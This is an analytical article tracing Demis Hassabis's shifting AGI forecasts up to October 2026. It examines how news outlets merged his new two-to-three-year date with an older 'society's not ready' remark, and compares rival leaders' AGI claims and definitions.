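# Reactions to Demis Hassabis's October 2026 AGI forecast and the debate over whether society is ready

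## What Hassabis forecast in October 2026

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away, which means late 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. Many news outlets reported the new forecast together with a warning that society is not prepared, and people have since debated both the date and the warning.

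Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video-game developer, then a neuroscientist. Gizmodo recounts that he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and that Google bought it in 2014. His best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

By the time of the October interview, Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind day to day. Google published the staff messages announcing the change, from him and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, in August 2026 as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the Gemini models and the frontier research. Pichai wrote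 that the new role would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". So when Hassabis made the forecast, he still advised the people training Google's models and had a stake in how the world regards them.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gave his definition in nearly those words in July, and reports of the October interview repeat it. In a talk at Stanford, whose transcript McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled the 1990s chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than the machine, because Kasparov could compete with it at chess and also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics, while Deep Blue could only play chess. On this view, a program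 that beats every human at many tasks is still not AGI if there are ordinary kinds of thinking it cannot do. These include original thinking, and Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI given only the physics of the early twentieth century would have to reach Einstein's results unaided. His definition does not require consciousness. At Stanford he called intelligence and consciousness "dissociable" and said he would prefer the first AGI systems to be tools.

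Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, which is a higher bar than AGI. People often confuse the two. When the host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced Hassabis in January 2026, he or she described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is close to a definition of superintelligence. Fortune (2023), by contrast, had described AGI as a machine that understands the world at least as well as a human. Hassabis also uses the word "singularity" in his talks to mean the historical era around the arrival of AGI.

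### The Wall Street Journal profile

Ben Cohen interviewed Hassabis for a Journal profile published on about 20 October 2026, because the newspaper's magazine had named him its technology innovator of the year. The magazine was to honour him and six others in New York on 29 October. Two English-language accounts quote the profile at some length. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, by Hunt (2026), appeared on the morning of 21 October, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, by Kanchwala, appeared a day later.

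Both accounts quote Hassabis as saying "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Both paraphrase his figure of two to three years, so the strength of his claim is unclear, though every account agrees on the number. Hunt writes in one place that Hassabis "expects" AGI in that time and in another that it "may arrive" then. "May" could mean odds of one in four, whereas "expects" presumably means odds above even. None of these accounts attaches a probability to the October figure, although Hassabis had attached one to earlier forecasts.

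He also seems to have offered little explanation for the change. Hunt calls it an open question what technical progress led him to shorten the estimate. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), pointed to the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, which raised 2.1 billion dollars in May 2026 and hopes to apply for its first clinical trial by the end of the year. The article doesn't quote Hassabis making that connection, and progress in drug design would be weak evidence about a system meant to have every human ability. He gave more relevant reasons earlier in the year at Stanford, where he said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had begun to be useful in people's work, and that several things he had thought further off were coming together at once.

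In the rest of the profile, Hassabis said he would first use AGI to study fundamental physics, alongside human scientists. He expects the public to benefit first in health, and he called the obstacles to curing cancer "hard things, but not impossible things". He also argued against regulating a technology before people understand it.

Neither Hunt nor Kanchwala reports Hassabis saying in this interview that society is not ready. The closest statement in Hunt's account is his description of winning as helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely, securely and for everyone's benefit. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) adds, in paraphrase, that he wants people to work out in advance how AGI will affect society. Only 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, attributes to him the view that the public is quite unprepared for what AGI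 could do to social values, the distribution of wealth and human life generally, but 程 gives no quotation for it. All of these accounts select from a long article, so the profile may well contain a remark that the English ones left out. In any case, Hassabis had said plainly five months earlier that society was not ready.

### How the forecast moved

Hassabis has been giving dates for AGI for years, and the sources for them vary in quality. The Stanford forecast has a transcript, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, published the week after Google's developer conference in May 2026, reports directly on an interview with him. The source for the World Economic Forum meeting at Davos in January 2026 is a summary, dig.watch's *The Day After AGI*. The source for the AI summit in Delhi a month later is an article on a minor technology site, *DeepMind Chief Sets AGI Clock to "5-10 Years"* (2026). Two summer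 interviews are reported in a newsletter, The AI Corner, first in *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* and then in a later issue. For the spring of 2025, the source is a Fortune headline that summarized his view as "just over 5 years".

| Date | Forecast | Arrival it implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "very general systems in the next few years" | no fixed range | Fortune |
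| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Fortune (headline: "just over 5 years") |
| May 2025 | around 2030 | around 2030 | Google's developer conference |
| December 2025 | five to ten years | end of 2030 to end of 2035 | public interview |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | even odds by about 2030 | dig.watch |
| February 2026 | five to ten years | early 2031 to early 2036 | *DeepMind Chief Sets AGI Clock* |
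| Early 2026 | three to five years | early 2029 to early 2031 | Kanchwala, from the Journal |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 (published in June) | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| July 2026 | two to five years | mid-2028 to mid-2031 | The AI Corner |
| August 2026 | 2030, at roughly 50% odds | even odds by 2030 | The AI Corner |
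| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Hunt; Kanchwala |

In 2023 Hassabis spoke of "very capable, very general systems", a weaker description than his current definition of AGI. He made the Stanford forecast in May, but it is often dated to June because the university released the recording on 18 June. His host refers to remarks Hassabis had made at Google's conference "earlier this week", which places the talk in May. The automatic transcript prints the year 2030 as "20, 30", which could be misread as twenty or thirty years, but the same sentence says AGI is only a few years away. 澎湃新闻 misreported the talk as a forecast of three to five years with an error of at most one year.

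In December 2025, Hassabis forecast AGI in five to ten years, which means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035, with a midpoint in mid-2033. His October 2026 forecast of two to three years has its midpoint in April 2029. Measured from the December baseline, he moved his forecast a little over four years earlier in ten months, which would be a dramatic change of mind.

In May 2025 Hassabis said around 2030. If that means the middle of the year, his forecast moved about fifteen months earlier, to April 2029, over nearly a year and a half. The shift is about the same when measured from the Stanford talk. The large figure comes almost entirely from the width of "five to ten years", whose far end puts the midpoint in the 2030s. The near end of that range, in the version he gave in March 2025, was already 2030. It seems more likely that Hassabis held a fairly steady view centred on 2030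 or somewhat later, and phrased it differently for different audiences, than that he swung from 2032 to 2030 to 2033 and back within a year. Kanchwala, comparing the conflicting figures for early 2026, also concludes that the exact path is in dispute.

The Journal's comparison, from three to five years down to two to three, also needs to be corrected for the time between the two forecasts. If Hassabis gave the earlier figure in January 2026, it meant January 2029 to January 2031. The October figure means October 2028 to October 2029. The early end therefore moved three months earlier, the midpoint nine months and the late end fifteen. So in October he mostly dropped the later dates. The July forecast of two to five years shows the same thing, since it already included the whole October range.

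"AGI by 2028" misstates Hassabis's forecast. He said "two to three years", which runs from the second half of October 2028 to the same point in 2029. Only about ten weeks of that range, a fifth of it, fall in 2028. He was speaking conversationally, so the dates are approximate, but 2028 is still the early edge of his forecast.

At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" when there was "huge uncertainty". His own forecast that day covered two years. In August he still left about half the probability for dates after 2030. By October his range was one year wide and ended in 2029. The published quotations do not show whether he had become much more confident in two months or was giving a best guess that he did not mean as a full account of his uncertainty.

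### What he has said about preparation

Hassabis was calling for international AI rules well before he shortened his AGI forecast to under three years. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he argued that norms and rules become more necessary as AGI gets closer, and that they work only if most countries accept them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025), comparing the problem to climate policy. The United States and Britain had just declined to sign the summit's statement.

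Hassabis appeared at Davos in January 2026 with Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic. dig.watch reports that both men worried that governments were doing too little to prepare for AI's effects on society, but its joint summary does not show how much of this concern was Hassabis's. Hassabis himself said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory". In Delhi the following month, he told the BBC that research into the threats from AI needed "to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026).

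Hassabis made his plainest statements about readiness in May 2026, when his AGI forecast was still 2030, give or take a year. He closed Google's developer conference by saying that people would one day look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". A few days later at Stanford, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked him what he had meant. Hassabis said, among other things, that society needed to hear it "because we don't have long to prepare for what that means".

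Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster, bringing a century of change in a decade. He sees getting the technology right as the first problem. If that goes well, the next is economic, because he thinks AGI could end scarcity and that every existing economic system assumes scarcity. He would leave later questions of meaning and purpose to philosophers. He was particularly critical of economists, who he said are "pretty skeptical" and ask him where AI is showing up in GDP. He thinks they should already be planning for a world of abundance, and he would like to see another Keynes.

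The economists have a point. They asked for evidence that the transformation had begun, and Hassabis answered with how large he expects it to be, which gives people who doubt his forecast no reason to plan around it. His better argument is that institutions move slowly, so if there is a serious chance he is right, waiting for growth figures to confirm it would use up most of the years available to prepare. That argument would hold with only a modest probability of AGI by 2030, even if he were wrong about the exact year.

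He also said the laboratories would not fix the problem by themselves because they are in a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A laboratory that takes longer to make a model safe loses ground to one that just releases it. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with scientists checking each step, even if that had taken perhaps ten years longer. He said the public was right to be concerned, and that the industry should prove the benefits to people by moving from talk of curing cancer to "actually cure cancer".

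In an Axios interview a week later, Hassabis said he had chosen his words at the conference partly to push governments, economists and the wider public to act, and he admitted they were "a little bit provocative". That is a reason to read his more vivid phrases as advocacy and to take his actual estimate from the dates he gave. He called the coming year of AI agents "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He described Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose abilities had caught businesses and governments off guard, as "a good warning shot across the bow". He also said that safety work needed to speed up and that his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough".

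In July he published an essay calling for a US-led standards body to test the most capable models. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quoted his description of the time left as a "precious window before AGI arrives". He told Axios that within eighteen months dangerous cyber capabilities, and more serious biological and nuclear ones, could be available in open-source models that no government controls. The Decoder quoted him as writing that "cautious optimism" is the sensible course when uncertainty is large and the stakes are high. In August he told his staff that he was stepping back from management because AGI felt "close at hand" and he wanted time to help influence what came next.

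On 14 October, about a week before the Journal profile, Hassabis spoke at an AI summit in Dublin. He called that year's break-ins to company networks by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said the harm had been limited because the systems were still fairly weak, but worse could follow within a year or two unless companies and governments improved security. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), drawing on Reuters, adds that he wanted the industry to borrow safety practices from nuclear power and biology. He also spoke of the need to balance regulation against opportunity, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). This warning was narrower than the one at Stanford because it concerned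 the security of AI systems that already exist or soon will, on a timescale shorter than his forecast for AGI.

His tone was milder in the Journal. He called the risks profound but said the future is "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana", and he described himself as "very much in the solutions business". He said people who raise a problem without having a solution "probably need to work harder".

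## How news outlets reported the forecast and the warning

In the five days after the Wall Street Journal published its profile of Hassabis, news sites in several countries ran their own short versions of it. Most of them reported the forecast correctly. Of six such versions, only one clearly attributes to Hassabis the view that the public is unprepared, and it does so without quoting him. Headline writers produced the phrase "society's not ready" in April 2025, eighteen months before the interview, by shortening an answer Hassabis had given to TIME magazine. Reports that he issued the forecast and the warning together in October 2026 are probably combining the new forecast with that older remark.

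### Accounts of the October forecast

The earliest of the six was Hunt's two-minute summary, published on the morning of 21 October by El-Balad, a general news site that also covers football and comic books. Hunt adds one observation to the interview, that Hassabis still belongs to the organisation building AGI, so his estimate is "not a detached prediction from the sidelines". Hunt treats this as a reason to pay attention to the change, but it could equally be a reason for caution, since Google benefits when people believe its technology is close to AGI. Hunt never mentions the Journal, so El-Balad's readers could not tell who had interviewed Hassabis.

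Kanchwala wrote the most careful version a day later, for the Free Press Journal in India. The article credits the Journal, as well as two smaller sites, Startup Fortune and Trending Topics, for material that wasn't in the profile. Startup Fortune had compared Hassabis with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2025 that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. Kanchwala warns that the two men use different definitions and that agreement on a number doesn't prove it right. Another weakness of the comparison is that Amodei's period ends in January 2028, nine months before Hassabis's range begins.

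Kanchwala cited Trending Topics for the security warning Hassabis had given in Dublin the week before. Kanchwala thinks the warning "sits uneasily" with Hassabis's remark to the Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But a person can want better security for the AI systems people use now and still think that lawmakers don't understand AGI well enough to write rules for it.

The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) gave much of its 22 October report to drug discovery, including Isomorphic Labs' claim that its latest software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. It then covered Hassabis's doubts about early legislation and his insistence that people who discuss risks should offer solutions. It did not include the warning about society's readiness.

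程 wrote a much more playful piece for the technology outlet QbitAI on 25 October. Its headline translates roughly as "Hassabis, taken off the shelf by Google, changes his tune on AGI", a joke about the August reorganisation in which Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. 程 remarks that the AGI next door arrived last month, a dig at OpenAI, whose president had announced the age of AGI in early September. 程 answers the question of whether AGI has come with 如来, a name for the Buddha whose two characters can be read as "as if come".

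Two European reports came out on 23 October. InternetUA reposted one from the Ukrainian news site zn.ua, whose writer had evidently read the Journal's profile itself. The zn.ua report links to the profile and quotes passages that the others left out, including Hassabis's remark that even with all his evenings back he would not have enough time to think. The French report, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), is for readers who use chatbots at home. It explains AGI with the example of an assistant that could compare prices, coordinate diaries and book a holiday almost unaided.

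| Account | Date | Year in headline | Is the range kept? | Readiness warning | Whose claim it is | Outside voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt (El-Balad) | 21 October | None | Yes | A closing remark about institutions | Hunt's, presented as Hassabis's meaning | None |
| Kanchwala (Free Press Journal) | 22 October | None | Yes; headline has "within three years" | No, only the Dublin warning about security | Hassabis's, via Trending Topics | Amodei, from January 2025 |
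| 澎湃新闻 | 22 October | None | Yes | No | None | None |
| InternetUA (from zn.ua) | 23 October | None | Yes, in the text | Partly: researchers neglected the consequences of AGI | Hassabis's, in paraphrase | None |
| 24matins | 23 October | 2028 | Yes, in the text | As a question: are we ready? | The site's own | None |
| 程 (QbitAI) | 25 October | None | Yes | Yes | Hassabis's, in paraphrase | Seven, several from September |

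None of the six articles quotes anyone responding to Hassabis. 程 lists seven people, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Those three spoke on 3, 6 and 24 September, weeks before the profile appeared, and 程 gives no dates for the other four. Because the articles set existing opinions next to the October forecast, readers could easily mistake those opinions for replies.

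Dobler (2026), in *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor*, took a more practical approach on 24 October for Dr. Web, a German site with a largely business readership. The headline gives the full range of two to three years, and the summary beneath it turns to the European Union's AI Act and the deadlines it sets for companies. This is useful to businesses but changes the subject, because companies have to meet those deadlines whether or not Hassabis is right about AGI.

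The six accounts also differ on smaller facts. 澎湃新闻 still calls Hassabis chief executive of Google DeepMind, and InternetUA calls him its head, although he had handed over the day-to-day work two months earlier. In Kanchwala's version of his Einstein Test, an AI trained on knowledge up to 1911 has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In the version given by 程 and InternetUA, the AI starts from what people knew by 1901 and has to reach the results of Einstein's 1905 papers. Hassabis may well have described the test both ways, but these are different tests, because an AI that knows the physics of 1911 already has special relativity to work from.

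### How the date and its certainty changed

The forecast range of October 2028 to October 2029 is awkward to fit into a headline, and editors shortened it with varying accuracy. Kanchwala's headline, "within three years", is accurate because it covers the whole range. 24matins used "dès 2028" ("as early as 2028"), which is literally correct, but a reader who sees only the headline will remember 2028. The article's opening paragraph gives "2028, or even 2029", which makes 2029 sound less likely, although most of the range falls in that year.

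A worse error appears on China Youth Online, which reposted the report by 澎湃新闻. The article gives the correct range in its headline and first paragraph, but the repost's one-line description has Hassabis saying that AGI may appear within two years and that computing power is still the bottleneck. "Within two years" ends where his range starts, so it leaves out every date he gave. The remark about computing power comes from an April interview, in which he called it the biggest bottleneck at the time, and the article doesn't show him repeating it in October. Search engines and social networks often display such descriptions under a link, so some people will have seen only the description.

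Editors can also distort how much a forecast seems to have changed by printing only one end of its range. In April 2025, when Hassabis was forecasting AGI in five to ten years, the website DailyAI ran *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025), whose title gave only the far end of that range. Someone who saw that headline, and then the French one in October 2026, would conclude that he had brought AGI forward by seven years. The midpoint of his range had moved by about three and a half years.

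Outlets also differed in how strongly they stated the forecast. InternetUA writes that AGI "may" appear in two to three years. 24matins says in its headline that Hassabis forecasts it, but in the text says only that it "could" appear. 程 opens with a line, in bold type and quotation marks, saying that AGI will completely arrive within two to three years, and the next sentence is about Hassabis's change of attitude. No other account attributes so definite a claim to him. The short quotations the other accounts share allow for a later date.

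The same few quotations appear in four languages because all the writers worked from one interview, some directly and some through other sites. Their agreement on "two to three years" makes it very likely that the Journal printed that figure, but it adds no evidence that AGI will arrive then.

### Where the words "not ready" came from

The phrase goes back to an interview Hassabis gave TIME in spring 2025, when the magazine put him on its list of the hundred most influential people. The interviewer asked what kept him up at night, and NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) quotes his answer at length. Hassabis first talked about international standards, and about cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the last steps towards AGI. He thought AGI might be five to ten years away and would not have been surprised if it came sooner. Either way, he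 said, it was coming very soon, and "I'm not sure society's quite ready for that yet." He added that people needed to think through how to control these systems and who should have access to them.

On 24 April, the Indian broadcaster NDTV paraphrased Hassabis's remarks in its headline as "AGI Is Coming, Society's Not Ready" and put quotation marks around the paraphrase, though he had not said either half in those words. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), the written interview, came out three days later, so NDTV presumably worked from a video or an extract that TIME had already released.

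The headline is fair enough as a summary, since a British speaker who is "not sure" that something is "quite ready" usually means that it isn't. But Hassabis also said "yet", which implies that people still have time to fix the problem, and he immediately named two tasks. Without that word and those tasks, his answer sounds like a verdict on society, when it was closer to a request for work on particular problems. NDTV also reports that two months earlier he had proposed institutions to do some of that work: a joint AGI research centre modelled on CERN, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects, and an international body above both.

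The wording changed little by little as other sites picked it up. On 25 April Ibon used "Society's Not Ready" in its headline, again in quotation marks. The article quotes most of the real sentence but puts "AGI is coming" and an ellipsis before it. Some weeks later Windows Central quoted Hassabis as saying "AGI is coming and I'm not sure society is ready", a sentence he never spoke. This version dropped the ellipsis and the words "quite" and "yet".

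Both April articles also made his answer more alarming by pairing it with a safety paper that Google DeepMind had published that month. As NDTV quotes it, the paper gave risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm, to help explain what the researchers meant by the term. NDTV presented those words as a warning that AGI may destroy humanity, and Ibon did much the same. Ibon's short article drew on three conversations in all, adding a 60 Minutes television interview and a hopeful remark about ending disease from The Economic Times.

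In May 2026, a journalist again used a similar phrase, writing in Axios that the surprise over Anthropic's Mythos model had shown "how we're not prepared" for the speed of progress. The Hassabis quotation that follows is milder, about a good warning shot across the bow.

Hassabis probably did not tell the Journal that "society is not ready". None of the October accounts quotes him saying it, though all of them quote "It's soon", and a blunt statement from a Nobel laureate that society was unprepared for something two years away would have been the obvious headline. The writer for zn.ua quoted more of the profile than most but included nothing closer than the paraphrase about neglected consequences. The profile might still contain a gentler version of the thought.

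### How older remarks entered the October story

The one article that attributes the warning to Hassabis is by 程, who seems most likely to have taken it from his remarks in May 2026, or from a retelling of them, and made it stronger. 程 places the warning under a subheading about standing at the foot of the singularity, an image Hassabis used that month at Google's developer conference and then in his talk at Stanford. The problems 程 lists, from the distribution of wealth to the human condition, are much like those Hassabis discussed at Stanford. A few lines later, 程 has him arguing that AI will win people over by curing serious diseases, which he also said at Stanford, according to the transcript published by McDowell. The same passage includes his October remarks on regulation without separating the two occasions.

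InternetUA's article has a milder form of the same problem. It calls the "foothills" remark recent, though Hassabis had made it five months earlier. It then reports that he admitted researchers had concentrated on building AGI and paid less attention to its consequences, and that he said people should now discuss what values AGI ought to support and how it will change institutions. The article next describes the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate on AGI that his laboratory had launched in September. His comments would fit that launch at least as well as a magazine profile. Because the article gives no source for them, readers can't safely date them to October.

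24matins dates the remarks in its French article to December, April, May and October, but struggles to explain why Hassabis had become more confident. It credits progress in AI agents and cites what he told Axios in May, when he was still forecasting AGI around 2030, so those comments can't show what changed his mind afterwards. It also lists what he thought AI still lacked in April, including the ability to keep learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. It doesn't report whether he thought anyone had solved those problems by October, which would help a good deal in judging the new forecast.

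Hunt ends the article by quoting Hassabis's remarks "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", and then writes that he "is saying" the next few years may be when institutions have to decide how to use, govern and contain such systems. Hassabis may agree, but both quotations are about timing, and the point about institutional readiness is Hunt's.

### A defence of the coverage

Journalists who attached a warning to the forecast were reflecting Hassabis's own views, as he has long urged caution. In November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he told Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and complained that some people in his field didn't realise they were handling dangerous material. By May 2026 he was telling audiences that there was little time to prepare, and he admitted choosing provocative words to get that across.

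The new forecast also makes the old warning more urgent. In May, when Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, he already thought time was short. By October he expected it sooner, and nobody has reported him saying that governments had caught up, so he probably still considered society unprepared. An article that printed only the new date would have left out the warning, which is the part of his thinking that matters most to people outside the industry.

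This defence holds for the gist of the warning, but it doesn't excuse putting quotation marks around words he never used or leaving out the dates. "Not ready" has meant different things on different occasions. He was talking mainly about international standards, control and access when he spoke to TIME in 2025, about economics at Stanford, and about hackers and company networks in Dublin. These problems need different solutions. Inspectors of unsafe AI projects wouldn't help society manage an economy without scarcity, and better network security wouldn't help with control or access. When an article merges these remarks into one statement that society isn't ready, readers can agree with it without knowing what should be done.

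Merging the forecast and the warning also hides a change of emphasis. In the Journal, Hassabis focused on solutions, health benefits and the harm that bad regulation could do. Someone who read the October forecast under a "not ready" headline would expect him to be calling for new laws, but on that occasion he argued against passing them too early.

Outlets can easily avoid the confusion. In a July headline, TechRadar quoted Hassabis's phrases "urgent action" and "precious window before AGI arrives", then added that it was all starting to feel "a bit Skynet", after the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. The joke is more alarmist than anything in the October coverage, but it is outside the quotation marks, so readers can see that it is TechRadar's. Kanchwala introduced the Dublin warning in a single sentence, stating when Hassabis gave it and which site reported it.

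## AI leaders who say AGI is here already or nearer than 2028

Two of Hassabis's rivals, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, declared in early September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Three others, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, have described AGI, or something harder to achieve, as likely before October 2028, when Hassabis's forecast range begins. None of the five is known to have responded to his October interview.

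### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman told journalists at a briefing that day that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

Accounts of the briefing differ on how firm Brockman was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites the Washington Post for the firmest version, "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether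 OpenAI was making a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman's case is still better than the slogan. Hassabis complained that Deep Blue could only play chess, but Astra can do many kinds of task. In OpenAI's video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

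The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests models on kinds of problems they have not met before, which earlier models were commonly criticized for failing. Astra scored 98.6%, according to Forlini, against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had also given TIME a preview in August for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI 的中场战事* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese summary of that article, describes sixteen AI agents working together on research-level mathematics, and an automated researcher that could do the work a junior AI researcher does in a week.

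Brockman added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. That is too vague to test, but if abilities arrive one at a time, anyone who waits for the last of them will recognise AGI only after most of its effects have begun. A system doesn't need every human ability to influence an employer's decision about hiring or help a criminal get into a network.

Most of the evidence for Astra's abilities comes from OpenAI, though. Forlini called one demonstration seamless but staged, and Fried cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the model could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

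Huang declared on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. His post, quoted in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026), congratulates OpenAI and mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors on which it trained Astra. Huang had been more guarded on a call with investors eleven days earlier, when he said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He then called such milestones "kind of senseless" compared with the fact that AI now did useful and profitable work.

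程 reports that Huang said on a podcast on 6 September that AGI is here now, then added that the odds of thousands of AI agents building Nvidia are zero. This account seems to combine two events. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* dates the qualification to March, when Huang first announced AGI and said an AI could run a billion-dollar company, but not Nvidia. TechSpot thinks he sounded like a salesman both times.

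### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

When Amodei appeared with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded Amodei of his prediction that a model would be able to do everything a human could in 2026 or 2027, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. Amodei replied, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off," according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum.

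Amodei argued that models good at programming and AI research help build the next generation of models, which are better at both, so progress speeds up. Some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code themselves and only edited what the model produced. Amodei thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. He also noted that AI can't so easily speed up other steps, such as making chips and completing training runs. Allowing for these, he said the whole process could take a few years, and that he found it very hard to see it taking longer.

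That is less precise than the "2026 to 2027" which 程 gives as Amodei's forecast in October. A few years from January 2026 could easily mean 2029, which is inside Hassabis's range. Amodei's later call for slower releases of frontier models doesn't give a new date, but it suggests he doesn't think there is plenty of time.

Hassabis, on the same stage, was more cautious. He said programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the output, while a chemist may have to make the compound and test it. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with a question or a theory, which he considered much harder than solving a problem somebody else had posed. He thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients" and didn't know whether the loop could close without people in it.

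Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese-language summary, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Either Altman's threshold doesn't require a system to handle unfamiliar problems, or he didn't consider the benchmark a good measure of that ability.

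Musk's forecasts are the least useful of the five. 程 says Musk has repeatedly predicted on social media that AI will overtake the smartest humans this year or next, but doesn't date the posts. At Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted much the same by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027. But in March 2024 he had written on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and 2025 passed without such a system, so his record gives no reason to expect the new forecast to be right. "Smarter than any human" is also closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

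### One model, several definitions

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Franzen (2026) quoted this definition in discussing the launch of Astra in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Other reporters gave different versions. Forlini's requires systems to outperform humans at *all* economically valuable work, while Constantin's refers to systems "generally smarter than humans".

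Whether a system counts as AGI depends on which definition is used. An AI that did most paid work better than people but failed badly at a tenth of it would meet the charter's definition but not Forlini's. The charter's wording doesn't exclude physical work, so nursing and plumbing presumably count. It also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people in the best-paid office jobs might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours.

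Huang uses a much weaker standard for AGI. When a conference host asked in September whether the AGI moment had come, Huang agreed that it had. In *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*, 龙 reports his explanation that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it is already superintelligent in that narrow field. This standard doesn't require general ability, so Deep Blue would have met it in 1997.

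At the same event, Huang dismissed predictions of sudden mass job losses as unscientific. He can announce AGI and still expect no great upheaval because he uses the term to mean a collection of very good specialised tools.

| What AGI requires | Who uses the definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people in particular fields | Huang | Yes, in his view |
| Human-like thinking across a range of digital settings | A World Economic Forum expert council | Arguably, since it works across ordinary software |
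| Better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Brockman thinks so; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind doesn't |
| Nobel-laureate level across many fields | Amodei | OpenAI's launch demonstrations don't show it |
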